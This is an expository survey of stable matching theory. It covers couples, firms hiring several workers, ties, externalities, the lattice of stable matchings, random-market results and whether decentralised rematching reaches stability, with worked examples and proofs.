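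The psychology market fits these assumptions well, with an average of 19 couples and 3,010 single applicants a year. The market for new doctors is harder to explain. In 2010 it had about 800 couples and 16,000 single graduates of American medical schools. That is far more couples than the square root of the number of singles, the growth rate assumed in an earlier version of the theorem. Ashlagi and colleagues extend the result to almost any number of couples that grows more slowly than the market, using a procedure that changes the order in which couples apply when one couple displaces another. They assume that there are more posts than applicants. They also show that if couples make up a fixed share of the market, the probability that no stable matching exists need not approach zero as the market grows.

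Biró and Klijn report a computer experiment that generated 1,000 random markets of 500 workers for each number of couples. With 25 couples, the most successful of three programs found a stable matching in 958 of the markets. The best result fell to 811 with 100 couples, and to 158 when every worker belonged to a couple. A program may miss a stable matching that exists, so these counts are lower limits, but they suggest that couples are a serious problem only when they are common.

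Another approach is to change the number of posts. In the example, if H had a second post, it could hire both s and q while p worked at G. Worker s would still prefer G, but G prefers p, so the matching would be stable. Nguyen and Vohra (2018), in *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings with Couples*, prove that a small change in the number of posts is always enough to make a stable matching possible. Whatever the size of the market, no firm gains or loses more than two posts, and the total number of posts does not fall and rises by at most four. They first find a stable matching in which workers may divide their time between jobs, similar to the half-matchings for roommates. They then round the shares to whole jobs step by step and adjust the number of posts to fit.

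This is a strong result for a market with an organiser who can create and abolish posts, but it helps much less when nobody is in charge. Glitzner (2026) points out in *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings* that the new matching need not be stable for the original numbers of posts. If H really wants only one worker, it will keep s and dismiss q, and the cycle starts again. Finding the adjustment can also be difficult. *Finding Integral Stable Matchings is PPAD-Complete* (2026) proves that the task is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in general. For some restricted kinds of couples' preferences, Glitzner reports a fast method that changes each firm's number of posts by at most one.

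### Firms that hire several workers

A stable matching still exists when firms hire several workers, as long as they judge each worker separately. In Gale and Shapley's college model, a college with $q$ places ranks individual applicants and holds the best $q$ who have applied. The proof of stability is almost the same as in the one-to-one case.

A weaker condition is enough. Let $\text{Ch}_f(S)$ be the group of workers that firm $f$ would choose if it could hire anyone in the set $S$. The firm's preferences are *substitutable* if, for every smaller set $S' \subseteq S$ and every worker $w$ in $S'$,

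$$w \in \text{Ch}_f(S) \implies w \in \text{Ch}_f(S').$$

In words, if the firm wants a worker when many others are available, it still wants her when some of them are not. A firm that picks the best $q$ workers meets this condition. So does a firm that hires the best accountant and the best engineer it can get, even though its interest in an engineer depends on whether it already has one. Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford introduced the condition in 1982 for a market with wages, and John Hatfield and Paul Milgrom used it in 2005 in a more general model of contracts.

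To see why substitutability suffices, suppose each firm makes offers to its favourite group among the workers who have not rejected it, and workers respond as in ordinary deferred acceptance. After each rejection, the firm chooses again from the remaining workers. Substitutability ensures that the new group includes every worker still holding its offer, so the firm never has to withdraw one. The procedure ends when no firm has a new offer to make.

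Suppose that firm $f$ prefers some other group $T$ to its current workers, and that every member of $T$ who does not already work for $f$ would prefer to work there. None of these workers rejected $f$, because a worker who rejects a firm ends up with something she likes better. So all of $T$ was available when $f$ made its last choice, and $f$ chose a different group. This contradicts the assumption that $f$ prefers $T$, so the matching is stable.

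The argument breaks down for a firm that wants two workers or neither. Take firm D, which needs both v and w and has no use for one alone, and firm E, which wants one worker and prefers v to w. Worker v prefers D, and w prefers E. This is the couples example with the two sides swapped:

- If D has both workers, E is empty, and w and E block.
- If E has v, then w is unemployed. D can hire both, since v prefers D to E and w prefers any job to none.
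- If E has w or nobody, v is unemployed, and v and E block.

D violates substitutability because it wants v only when w is also available. In the deferred acceptance procedure, D would make offers to v and w, lose w to E, and then have to withdraw its offer to v, who may already have turned down E in favor of D.

A stable matching can still exist with a complementarity of this kind, as the psychology market shows, but it is no longer guaranteed. Biró and Klijn cite a theorem by Hatfield and Kominers that if firms have substitutable preferences, no class of couples' preferences wider than the substitutable ones can guarantee a stable matching.

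Complementarity can also come from the size of a job. If a full-time worker fills two places and a part-time worker fills one, a firm may have to let two part-timers go to hire one full-timer. *Stability Notions for Hospital Residents with Sizes* (2025) reports that deciding whether such a market has a stable matching is NP-hard even if each list has at most three names and each firm has at most two places.

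### Three-sided markets

Knuth asked whether the theory could extend to three groups, such as men, women and dogs, that form households of three. If every agent ranks pairs of partners, a stable matching may not exist. *Three-Dimensional Popular Matching with Cyclic Preferences* (2021) notes that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

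In a simpler version, men care only about women, women only about dogs, and dogs only about men. A matching is stable if no man, woman and dog would all prefer to form a household together. Deferred acceptance does not work here, because a woman who receives proposals from two men has no preference between them. Still, *Three-dimensional Stable Matching with Cyclic Preferences* (2018) recounts proofs that a stable matching always exists with three agents in each group, and later with four. Many expected this to hold for any number.

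Lam and Plaxton (2019), in *On the Existence of Three-Dimensional Stable Matchings with Cyclic Preferences*, proved that a stable matching does not always exist when three groups have cyclic preferences, and that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Their method gave a counterexample with 90 agents in each group. *Instances of small size with no weakly stable matching for three-sided problem* (Lerner, 2021) reduced this to 20. Small markets of this kind are therefore a poor guide to larger ones.

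### Ties and circular preferences

The model so far has assumed that no agent is indifferent between two partners. With ties, one has to decide whether an agent who neither gains nor loses would join a blocking pair. There are three common answers:

- A matching is *weakly stable* if no pair exists in which both members would gain.
- It is *strongly stable* if no pair exists in which one would gain and the other would not lose.
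- It is *super-stable* if no pair outside the matching exists in which neither would lose.

In all three cases the matching must also be individually rational. A weakly stable matching always exists in a two-sided market, because agents can break their ties arbitrarily and then run deferred acceptance. If two agents would both gain by leaving this matching for each other, they would also gain under the rankings without ties, which is impossible because the matching is stable under those rankings. Gale and Shapley broke ties this way when they required an indifferent applicant to list the colleges in some order.

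How agents break ties can affect how many of them find a partner. Suppose that one worker is indifferent between two firms. The first firm wants only her, and the second prefers her but would accept another worker instead, who wants only that firm. Matching her with either firm can give a weakly stable matching. Both workers have jobs if she goes to the first firm, but if she goes to the second, the other worker and the first firm are left unmatched.

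A tiny market may have no matching that meets the stricter conditions. Suppose one firm with one post is indifferent between two workers who both want it. Whichever worker it hires, the other would gain by replacing her and the firm would not lose, so no matching is strongly stable. If two firms and two workers are all indifferent between their possible partners, every complete matching is strongly stable because nobody can gain, but none is super-stable.

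Weak stability is enough if changing partners takes any effort, because an indifferent agent will then stay put. Strong stability is more appropriate if the agent who gains can easily persuade the indifferent one to move, perhaps with a small favour.

The proof also needs each agent's preferences to form a ranking. Suppose a worker prefers firm A to B, B to C, and C to A, and all three firms want her. Whichever firm she joins, she and another firm will block the matching. Farczadi, Georgiou and Könemann (2014), in *Stable marriage with general preferences*, show that deciding whether a stable matching exists is NP-complete if agents on one side may have arbitrary preferences, including cycles like this one.

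### Agents who care about other matches

With externalities, agents care about other agents' matches, as when a firm cares whom its rivals employ, so they have to compare whole matchings. The definition of a blocking pair is then incomplete, because two agents must predict what everyone else will do to know whether they will gain by leaving their partners.

Consider two firms, K and L, and two workers, t and u. Both workers prefer K to L and either job to none. L prefers either worker to nobody. K wants most of all for L's post to stay empty. After that, it prefers t to u and u to nobody.

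Suppose first that agents expect everyone else to stay as they are, so that abandoned partners remain alone.

- In the matching K-t, L-u, firm K can take u from L. Worker u gains, and K expects L to be left with nobody, so K and u block.
- In the matching K-u, L-t, firm K and worker t block in the same way.
- If L is empty, at least one worker is free, and L and that worker block.
- If K is empty, at least one worker is free, and K and that worker block.

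No matching is stable, even though the market has two sides and nobody wants more than one partner. The agents' expectations are also wrong. Each time K takes L's worker, L hires the worker K just dropped.

Now suppose that K foresees this. In the matching K-t, L-u, K has no reason to take u, because doing so would leave K with a worker it likes less and L with t. The only other possible blocking pair is L and t, and t prefers K. The matching is now stable, although the preferences have not changed.

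Pairs block a matching less often when they are more cautious about how others will respond. Under the most cautious rule, a pair leaves only if both members would gain however the others responded. Every matching that is stable when pairs expect one particular response is also stable under this rule, because a pair that gains under every response also gains under that one. But the rule assumes very timid agents, since a firm would pass up a much better worker if even one response, however unlikely, would leave it worse off.

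## Several stable matchings and who gains from each

A market can have more than one stable matching. The smallest example has two firms and two workers, who all prefer any partner to none:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | W1 | W2 |
| F2 | W2 | W1 |
| W1 | F2 | F1 |
| W2 | F1 | F2 |

The matching F1-W1, F2-W2 gives both firms their first choice and both workers their last. It is stable because neither firm wants to swap, although both workers do. The matching F1-W2, F2-W1 gives both workers their first choice and both firms their last, and it is stable because neither worker wants to swap. Deferred acceptance ends after one round with the first matching if the firms propose, and with the second if the workers propose.

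### What the proposing side gains

A worker is a *stable partner* of a firm if at least one stable matching pairs them. Gale and Shapley proved that when firms propose, every firm gets its best stable partner. As Roth explains, they did this by showing that a firm's stable partners never reject it during the procedure.

To see why, suppose the firms make their offers one at a time and a stable partner rejects a firm. Let the first such rejection be worker $w$ rejecting firm $f$, and let $\mu$ be a stable matching that pairs them.

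- Since $\mu$ is individually rational, $w$ finds $f$ acceptable. She must have rejected it for a firm $g$ that she likes better.
- Firm $g$ made $w$ an offer, so every worker it prefers to $w$ has already rejected it. None of them is a stable partner of $g$, because $f$ is the first firm to lose a stable partner.
- In $\mu$, then, $g$ has a worker it likes less than $w$, or nobody. So $g$ and $w$ block $\mu$, which contradicts its stability.

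Each matched firm therefore has its best stable partner. If a firm ends up alone, every worker it would accept has rejected it, so it has no stable partner.

The workers get their worst stable partners. Suppose $w$ ends up with $f$, but would do worse in some other stable matching. In that matching $f$ does worse too, because $w$ is $f$'s best stable partner. Then $w$ and $f$ would block that matching, which contradicts its stability.

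This outcome is the firm-optimal matching. When workers propose, the same argument gives the worker-optimal matching, which is best for every worker and worst for every firm.

"Best" here means best among stable matchings. Some firms may do better in an unstable matching, as in Roth's example of two firms that would like to swap workers. But Roth also proved that no matching, stable or not, is better for every firm than the best stable one. This is easy to see when the two sides are equal in number and everyone is acceptable. A firm can only gain by getting a worker who rejected it. The last worker to receive an offer rejected nobody, so whichever firm gets her in the new matching does not gain.

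### How the stable matchings fit together

The conflict between the two sides extends to every pair of stable matchings. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be two stable matchings, let $F'$ be the firms that prefer $\mu$ to $\nu$, and let $W'$ be the workers who prefer $\nu$ to $\mu$.

1. Every firm in $F'$ has a partner in $\mu$, since it would not prefer being alone to what it has in $\nu$. That partner belongs to $W'$, because if she also preferred $\mu$, the two would block $\nu$.
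2. In the same way, every worker in $W'$ has a partner in $\nu$, and that partner belongs to $F'$.
3. No two agents share a partner, so step 1 means that $W'$ is at least as large as $F'$, and step 2 means the reverse. The two groups are therefore equal in size, and their members are matched to each other in both $\mu$ and $\nu$.

The same is true of the firms that prefer $\nu$ and the workers who prefer $\mu$. So if every firm likes $\mu$ at least as well as $\nu$, every worker likes $\nu$ at least as well as $\mu$.

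We can also combine the two matchings by giving each firm whichever of its two partners it prefers. This takes the pairs of $F'$ and $W'$ from $\mu$ and all other pairs from $\nu$, so no two firms get the same worker. Each worker gets the partner she likes less. The combined matching is stable. If a firm and a worker blocked it, the firm would prefer her to both its partners, and she would prefer the firm to the partner she likes less. They would then also block the original matching that gives her that partner.

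Giving each firm its less preferred partner also produces a stable matching. The stable matchings therefore form a lattice, a set in which any two members can be combined in these two ways. The firm-optimal matching is at one end and the worker-optimal matching is at the other. Roth reports that Knuth credited this result to the mathematician John Conway.

### Who stays unmatched

These three steps also show that the same agents are unmatched in every stable matching. An agent with a partner in only one of $\mu$ and $\nu$ would prefer that matching, but everyone who prefers one of the two has a partner in both. McVitie and Wilson published this theorem in 1970.

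An agent who is unmatched in one stable matching therefore has nothing to gain from a different one. *The Large Core of College Admission Markets* (Biró, Hassidim and colleagues, 2020) describes how a version of the theorem settled whether changing the matching procedure could send more American doctors to rural hospitals, as some people had suggested. It could not, because every stable matching fills the same posts.

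The theorem can fail if agents also care about the terms of a match. Hungarian colleges, for example, offer some places with state funding and others for a fee. Suppose a college has one place of each kind. It prefers a rich applicant to a poor one, but wants to fill both places. The rich applicant prefers a funded place but will pay if necessary, and the poor applicant will come only with funding.

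Giving the funded place to the rich applicant and leaving the other place empty is stable. Charging the rich applicant and funding the poor one is also stable. The second outcome fills one more place and is better for the poor applicant, but the rich applicant prefers the first. Using Hungarian admissions data, Biró and colleagues found a stable outcome that placed 1.9 per cent more applicants than deferred acceptance did. About 2,100 people gained a place and about 600 lost one.

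### A compromise between the two sides

With three agents on each side, there can be a stable matching between the two extremes. In this market the preferences run in a cycle:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | W1 | W2 | W3 |
| F2 | W2 | W3 | W1 |
| F3 | W3 | W1 | W2 |
| W1 | F2 | F3 | F1 |
| W2 | F3 | F1 | F2 |
| W3 | F1 | F2 | F3 |

Three of the six complete matchings are stable:

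- F1-W1, F2-W2, F3-W3 gives every firm its first choice and every worker her third.
- F1-W2, F2-W3, F3-W1 gives everyone their second choice.
- F1-W3, F2-W1, F3-W2 gives every worker her first choice and every firm its third.

In the second matching, a firm could gain only by hiring its first choice, but that worker ranks the firm last. Deferred acceptance never produces this matching, because it leads to the first when firms propose and the third when workers propose.

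The second matching is the median stable matching. To define it in general, suppose the number $K$ of stable matchings is odd. Each agent lists its partners from best to worst, with one entry per matching, and takes the one in place $(K+1)/2$. *An Experimental Study of Decentralized Matching* (Echenique, Robinson-Cortés and Yariv, 2023) cites a proof by Teo and colleagues that these choices always form a stable matching.

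This follows from the lattice. Let $k = (K+1)/2$. For any $k$ of the stable matchings, giving each firm the worst of its partners in them produces another stable matching. We do this for every choice of $k$ matchings, then give each firm its best partner among the results. A firm's best result comes from the $k$ matchings it likes most, and its worst partner in those is its middle partner. Workers' interests are opposed to firms', so workers get their middle partners too.

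If $K$ is even, there are two middle places, and the two-firm example has no compromise. Finding a median matching can also be hard. Echenique and colleagues point out that nobody knows a simple procedure for it, although participants in their experiment reached the median matching more often than any other.

### How much is at stake in a large market

Ten copies of the two-firm example together form a market with 20 agents on each side. If everyone prefers the agents in their own copy to all others, each copy has two stable matchings, so the whole market has $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Hoffman, Levy and Mossel (2023) report in *Stable matchings with correlated Preferences* that the largest possible number of stable matchings with $n$ agents on each side is at least about $2.28^n$.

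Random markets, where every ranking is equally likely, have far fewer stable matchings. With $n$ agents on each side, the expected number is about $n \ln n / e$, an earlier result of Pittel's that he restates in *On likely solutions of the stable matching problem* (2017). For 1,000 agents on each side, that is about 2,500. Proposers get partners ranked around $\ln n$ on their own lists on average, as the earlier count of offers implies, while the other side gets partners ranked around $n/\ln n$. For 1,000 agents on each side, these average ranks are about 7 and 145.

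Pittel also proved that in every stable matching of a large random market, the product of the two sides' average ranks is roughly $n$. When one side does better, the other does worse, but not by the same amount. Some stable matching gives both sides an average rank of about $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 32 when there are 1,000 on each side. In this matching, firms do about 25 places worse on average than in the firm-optimal matching, and workers do more than 110 places better.

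The choice almost disappears if one side has a single extra agent. Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2017), in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets*, simulated markets with 1,000 agents on one side and slightly different numbers on the other. If the 1,000 agents are firms, the results are:

| Number of workers | Firms' average rank, firm-optimal matching | Firms' average rank, worker-optimal matching | Firms with several stable partners |
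|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 136.2 | 155.1 | 12.3% |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 137.3 | 94.5% |
| 1,001 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 12.2% |

When there are as many workers as firms, the firms' results depend heavily on which side proposes, but adding or removing one worker makes them depend mainly on which side is smaller.

The theorem on unmatched agents helps to explain this. With 1,001 workers, the same worker is unmatched in every stable matching. Without her, the market is balanced and may have thousands of stable matchings. When she is added back, a matching remains stable only if no firm prefers her to its own worker. In the worker-optimal matching of the balanced market, an average firm gets its 137th choice, so about 137 firms would prefer an extra worker chosen at random to their own. In the firm-optimal matching, only about seven would. The unmatched worker is less popular than a random one, but the matchings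 that remain stable are still likely to be close to the firm-optimal one.

Adding one agent reduces the number of stable matchings, but it has a larger effect on how much agents can gain or lose between them, which also shrinks. Pittel showed that the expected number is still about $n/(e \ln n)$, or 53 in a market of this size. A few small groups of agents can produce this many, because six groups that can each be matched in two ways independently give $2^6 = 64$ combinations. Most agents have the same partner in every stable matching.

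Even when both sides are the same size, one agent can remove much of the proposers' advantage. Suppose firms propose, and one worker, who knows everyone's rankings, refuses every firm she likes less than her best stable partner. The firms she refuses make offers to other workers, who then do better too. *One Strategic Woman* proves that in a typical large market with $n$ agents on each side, this lowers the average rank workers give their matched firms from around $n/\ln n$ to around $2\ln n$, where rank 1 is the favorite. With 1,000 agents on each side, the average falls from about 145 to 14.

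All these results assume that agents' rankings have nothing in common. Hoffman and colleagues studied a model in which each agent's ranking is a random variation on a common one. Each pair of names that a ranking puts in the opposite order to the common ranking multiplies its probability by a factor $\phi$ between 0 and 1. In this model the number of stable matchings grows exponentially with the size of the market. Agents mostly compete with others of similar standing, so the market breaks up into many small groups, and the total number of stable matchings is the product of the numbers in each group.

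But the choice between these matchings hardly affects average ranks. In *Random Matching Markets with Correlated Preferences*, Wang (2026) proves that in the same model, every stable matching gives all agents partners of nearly their own standing. As the market grows, both sides' average ranks approach half the length of the list, whoever proposes. The smaller side's advantage also disappears, unless the two sides are extremely unequal in size.

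Wang describes this as the effect of even a weak correlation, but the model assumes a lot of agreement in large markets. With $\phi = 0.9$, agents often disagree about the order of two neighbours in the common ranking. But by a bound that Wang uses, the chance that a given firm ranks a given worker 100 or more places away from their position in the common ranking is below 1 in 18,000. In a market of a million workers, firms would therefore agree almost perfectly about who is in the top one per cent.

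The choice among stable matchings can still matter a lot when preferences are mostly local. Rheingans-Yoo (2024), in *Large random matching markets with localized preference structures can exhibit large cores*, bases preferences on a "small-world" network, in which most links are local and a few reach far. There, agents can gain substantially by misreporting their preferences, even when the market is large and its sides are unequal in size. They could not gain this way if each had only one stable partner.

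Ashlagi and colleagues list several real markets, including the one for new American doctors, where researchers found an almost unique stable matching. Some of this evidence comes from the rankings people report, and Rudov (2024) warns in *Fragile Stable Matchings* that these may differ from people's true preferences.

### Markets with only one stable matching

Running deferred acceptance once with each side proposing shows whether a market has only one stable matching. If the results agree, every agent's best and worst stable partners are the same, so no other stable matching exists. In the hiring example with firms A, B and C, when the workers propose, x proposes to B, while y and z both propose to A, which keeps y. Worker z then proposes to B, is rejected, and ends up at C. The result is B-x, A-y, C-z, the same as when the firms propose.

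This market has only one stable matching because of mutual first choices. B and x rank each other first, so they would block any matching that separated them, and every stable matching must pair them. With B and x removed, A and y rank each other first among the remaining agents, so every stable matching must pair them too. Only C and z remain. Whenever pairs who rank each other first can be removed in this way until nobody is left, the stable matching is unique.

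Aligned preferences guarantee that this works. Preferences are aligned if one table gives a value to every firm-worker pair, and all agents rank their possible partners by these values. For example, the value could be the output of the pair, which the partners share equally. Suppose that all values are different and everyone prefers any partner to none:

| | W1 | W2 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
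| F2 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| F3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The largest value in the table is 9, so F1 and W1 are each other's first choice. Without their row and column, the largest value is 6, so F2 and W3 match next, which leaves F3 and W2. Any table without ties has a single largest value at every step, so there is always a next pair to match.

No such table can represent the two-firm example. F1 prefers W1 to W2, so F1-W1 would need a higher value than F1-W2. The other three participants' preferences would require F1-W2 to have a higher value than F2-W2, F2-W2 a higher value than F2-W1, and F2-W1 a higher value than F1-W1. These can't all hold, because F1-W1 would need a higher value than itself.

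The stable matching can be unique even when preferences are not aligned. If all firms rank the workers identically, for instance, the top worker and her favourite firm are each other's first choice, so every stable matching pairs them. The same is then true of the next worker and her favourite among the remaining firms, and so on, however the workers rank the firms.

In *Unique stable matchings*, Gutin, Neary and Yeo (2021) give a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness. If a worker's first choice is firm $f$, no stable matching can give $f$ anyone it ranks below her, because she and $f$ would form a blocking pair. So $f$ and those lower-ranked workers can be deleted from each other's lists. Firms' first choices rule out partners for workers in the same way, and the shorter lists may allow further deletions. With equal numbers of workers and firms, all acceptable to each other,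 the stable matching is unique exactly when repeating these deletions leaves one name on every list. In the two-firm example, the process deletes nothing, since each agent's first choice ranks that agent last.

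## Whether rematching one pair at a time ends in stability

Deferred acceptance starts with nobody matched, and one side makes all the offers. In most markets, many agents already have partners, and either side can approach the other. The simplest model of such a market starts from any matching. If there is a blocking pair, its two members leave any partners they have and match with each other. Their former partners are now alone, and everyone else stays as they were. Theorists call this step *satisfying* the blocking pair. The step repeats as long as the new matching has a blocking pair. An agent who would rather be alone than with its partner can also leave. This process can stop only at a stable matching, but it may go on forever.

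### A match that goes round in a circle

In the two-firm example, F1 prefers W1 and F2 prefers W2, while W1 prefers F2 and W2 prefers F1. Suppose F1 has hired W1, and F2 and W2 are unmatched.

1. W1 leaves F1 for F2.
2. F2 drops W1 for W2.
3. W2 leaves F2 for F1.
4. F1 drops W2 for W1, and the market is back where it started.

Each step makes both members of the new pair better off but leaves someone else without a partner, so after four steps nobody has gained. Workers and firms take turns switching to a partner they prefer, starting with a worker. In deferred acceptance, only the side that receives offers switches to partners it prefers, so no earlier matching can recur.

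At every step of this loop, the two unmatched agents also form a blocking pair. If they pair up, the loop ends and the matching is stable.

Hoefer and Wagner, in *Locally Stable Marriage with Strict Preferences*, point out that every sequence of rematches ends if preferences are aligned. If we list the values of all current pairs from highest to lowest, each rematch moves the list up in dictionary order, because a blocking pair is worth more than any pair it breaks up. No list can therefore occur twice, so rematching cannot loop.

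In 1976, Donald Knuth gave his own example of a rematching loop, with three agents on each side. He asked whether every matching has at least one path to stability and, if so, whether a short one exists.

### A path from every matching

In *Random Paths to Stability in Two-Sided Matching*, Roth and Vande Vate (1990) proved that a path to stability exists from every matching in a two-sided market by showing how to construct one. Klaus and Klijn explain a version of this construction by picturing agents entering a room one after another.

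First, every agent who would rather be alone leaves its partner. The room starts out empty, and two things have to be true of it after every round. Nobody inside has a partner outside, and no blocking pair has both its members inside. Each round begins in one of two ways:

- If an outsider forms a blocking pair with someone in the room, the outsider enters and matches with its favourite among the insiders who would have it. Its old partner, if any, stays outside alone.
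- If no outsider does, any outsider enters, together with its partner if it has one. This creates no blocking pair in the room, because no insider and outsider were a blocking pair before.

An entry of the first kind can create a blocking pair inside the room. Suppose the newcomer is firm $f$, and it takes worker $w$ from firm $g$. Firm $f$ now has the worker it likes best among those in the room willing to match with it, $w$ is better off than before, and everyone else in the room except $g$ keeps the same match. So any blocking pair inside must contain $g$. Firm $g$ then matches with the worker it likes best among those in the room who would form a blocking pair with it. If she leaves another firm for $g$, that firm does the same.

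During this chain, workers in the room switch only to firms they prefer, so the chain has to end. It ends when a worker without a job matches with the displaced firm, or when no worker in the room wants that firm and it stays unmatched. The room then has no blocking pair. When the newcomer is a worker, the same argument works with the two sides exchanged.

Every round adds at least one agent to the room and removes none, so eventually everyone is inside and the matching is stable. Every rematch satisfies a blocking pair, so the rematches form a path to stability.

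In the hiring example, the process can start from A-x, B-z, C-y. C and y enter the room together, then A and x, and the room has no blocking pair. B, still outside, prefers x to z, and x prefers B to A, so B enters and takes x, leaving z outside. A, now without a worker, takes y from C. C finds nobody, because x and y both prefer the firms they have. Then z enters and joins C. The result is B-x, A-y, C-z, the only stable matching.

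The chain inside the room is deferred acceptance on a small scale. If everyone starts alone, and all the workers enter before the firms follow one at a time, the path is McVitie and Wilson's version of deferred acceptance and ends in the firm-optimal matching. The two-firm loop cannot occur within a round, because only one side switches to partners it prefers until no pair in the room wants to rematch.

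The argument also applies when a new agent joins a stable market, since the newcomer is in the same position as someone entering the room. Blum, Roth and Rothblum (1997) similarly model markets for senior jobs, where retirements and new posts disrupt the matching and decentralised offers and acceptances can restore stability.

The path is less convincing as a description of behaviour. A displaced firm considers only workers in the room, even if a better worker outside would come. Real agents have no reason to limit themselves this way. The theorem shows that a path to stability exists, but something else must lead the market along it.

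### When chance picks the pair

Chance is enough. There are only finitely many matchings, and each has a path to stability, so some number $L$ of steps is enough from any of them. Suppose that whenever a matching is unstable, each blocking pair has a chance of at least $p > 0$ of being the next to form, and so does the departure of each agent who would rather be alone. From any matching, the chance of reaching stability within the next $L$ steps is then at least $p^L$. The chance that the market is still unstable after $kL$ steps is at most

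$$(1 - p^L)^k,$$

which goes to zero as $k$ grows. The process therefore reaches a stable matching with probability one. In the two-firm example, if the two blocking pairs are equally likely at each step, the chance that the match is still going round after 20 steps is about one in a million.

Rudov allows some blocking pairs to be more likely to rematch than others. The chances can vary over time and depend on who is likely to meet or who gains most, as long as no blocking pair is ever more than $\kappa$ times as likely as another. With $n$ agents on each side there are at most $n^2$ blocking pairs, so each has a chance of at least $1/(\kappa n^2)$ of rematching next. Agents need no plan and only have to recognise the blocking pairs they belong to.

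It does matter that the chances stay above a fixed minimum. Suppose that in the two-firm example the two unmatched agents pair up at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)^2$, and otherwise the match moves on. This probability is always positive, but it shrinks so fast that the loop continues forever with probability

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

In *Stochastic Stability for Roommate Markets*, Klaus, Klijn and Walzl (2008) let two agents who are not a blocking pair match by mistake with a small probability. These mistakes keep the market from ever settling permanently, but as they become rarer, the market spends almost all its time in stable matchings.

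Convergence with probability one gives no useful limit on the waiting time, and it leaves open which stable matching the market reaches.

### When mutual favourites always go first

The two-firm loop depends on odd choices, because at every step someone passes up a better partner. In the first step, F2 takes W1 even though it prefers W2, who is free and would accept. Schipper and Zhang make the same objection to Knuth's loop in *Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc* (2025). They call a blocking pair mutually optimal if neither member could do better in any other blocking pair. Such pairs seem the most likely to form, and in Knuth's example, matching just one of them takes the market out of the loop.

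But a market can loop even if mutually optimal pairs always go first. Schipper and Zhang construct one with four agents on each side, in which eight rematches lead back to the same matching and each step has exactly one mutually optimal pair. Rudov had independently found an example with five agents on each side.

Schipper and Zhang conclude that a decentralised market needs some friction to become stable, where friction is anything that occasionally keeps mutual favourites apart. In their process, a mutually optimal pair forms with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and a pair that is the best available for only one of its members forms with probability $\varepsilon$. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, the process reaches a stable matching with probability one. This result relies on a theorem by Ackermann and colleagues that there is a path from every unstable matching to a stable one on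 which each new pair is the best available for at least one member.

Many markets do not need friction to reach stability. The process works without it if mutual first choices can be removed one after another until nobody is left, as in the hiring example, and if chance decides which pair forms when several mutually optimal pairs exist. A pair who are each other's first choice eventually forms and never breaks up, then the same happens with the next pair among those remaining, and so on.

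### When abandoned partners must pair up

In his own process, Knuth instead assumed equal numbers on both sides and required the two abandoned partners to match with each other immediately. This rule might suit an exchange in which everyone must have a partner at all times.

Under this rule the answer to his question is no. Chen (2019), in *Reaching Stable Marriage via Divorces is Hard*, reports that Tamura and, independently, Tan and Su found matchings from which no sequence of such exchanges leads to stability. In Tamura's smallest market, everyone finds everyone acceptable:

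| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | W1 | W3 | W2 | W4 |
| F2 | W2 | W4 | W3 | W1 |
| F3 | W3 | W1 | W4 | W2 |
| F4 | W4 | W2 | W1 | W3 |
| W1 | F2 | F4 | F1 | F3 |
| W2 | F3 | F1 | F2 | F4 |
| W3 | F4 | F2 | F3 | F1 |
| W4 | F1 | F3 | F4 | F2 |

Suppose the matching starts as F1-W1, F2-W2, F3-W4, F4-W3. The only blocking pair is F4 and W1. When they match, their former partners, F1 and W3, have to pair up. Now the only blocking pair is F3 and W3, and when they match, F1 and W4 have to pair up. Six more exchanges follow in the same way, and the eighth restores the original matching. Choosing a blocking pair at random can't break this cycle, because there is exactly one at every step.

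If abandoned partners may stay alone, the same market reaches stability in four steps. As before, F4 takes W1, and then F3 leaves W4 for W3. W4 is now alone. F4 prefers her to W1, and she prefers F4 to being alone, so they match. This leaves F1 and W1 alone, and they pair up. Every firm now has its first choice, so the matching is stable. Under Knuth's rule, F4 could not have hired W4, because she would already have been matched with F1, her favourite.

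Tan and Su showed that Knuth's rule always allows a path to a stable matching when each side has at most three agents and all of them are acceptable to one another. Chen proved that deciding whether such a path exists is NP-hard when some agents find others unacceptable. In that case, the rule also prevents a blocking pair from forming if the partners they would leave do not accept each other.

### Roommates, couples and larger groups

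In the roommate problem, a stable matching may not exist, and then rematching never ends. Klaus and colleagues describe the general outcome as an absorbing set of matchings. Once the process enters this set, it never leaves and keeps moving among the matchings in it. A stable matching is an absorbing set with one member.

Chung proved in 2000 that roommates have a path to stability from every matching if there are no odd rings. An odd ring is a circle of an odd number of agents, at least three, in which each prefers the next agent to the previous one and the previous one to being alone. Diamantoudi and colleagues showed that with strict preferences, a path exists whenever a stable matching does, even if there are odd rings. They choose a stable matching as a target and prove that a few rematches can always increase the number of pairs the current matching shares with it. The path may still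 end in a different stable matching. Unlike the proof with the room, this one assumes that a stable matching exists.

Ties in agents' preferences can leave no path to a stable matching, even when one exists. In an example from Chung, the only stable matching pairs agent 1 with agent 2 and agent 3 with agent 4, but agent 1 is indifferent between agent 2 and being alone. If agent 1 starts out alone, he never gains by pairing with anyone, and the other three form an odd ring and keep rematching forever.

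Klaus and Klijn prove that if couples' preferences are responsive, even if only over acceptable jobs, there is always a path to a stable matching. Without this condition, the process can fail even when a stable matching exists. Their example has two couples, three firms and one stable matching. From a certain other matching, only one move is possible at every step, and five moves lead back to the start, so the process never reaches the stable matching. Twice in the loop, one partner loses a job and the other then quits, which frees a post for the next move.

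Larger groups can make stability easier or harder to reach. *A characterization of the von Neumann and Morgenstern stable set* (2026) proves that in matching markets where whole coalitions can rematch at once, any matching can reach the core in at most three moves. But if agents care about the groups themselves, a path to stability may not exist. Diamantoudi and colleagues give an example with three agents who may live alone, in pairs or all together. The only stable arrangement is for all three to live together, but each agent likes one particular pair better, and the three pairs replace one another in an endless loop.

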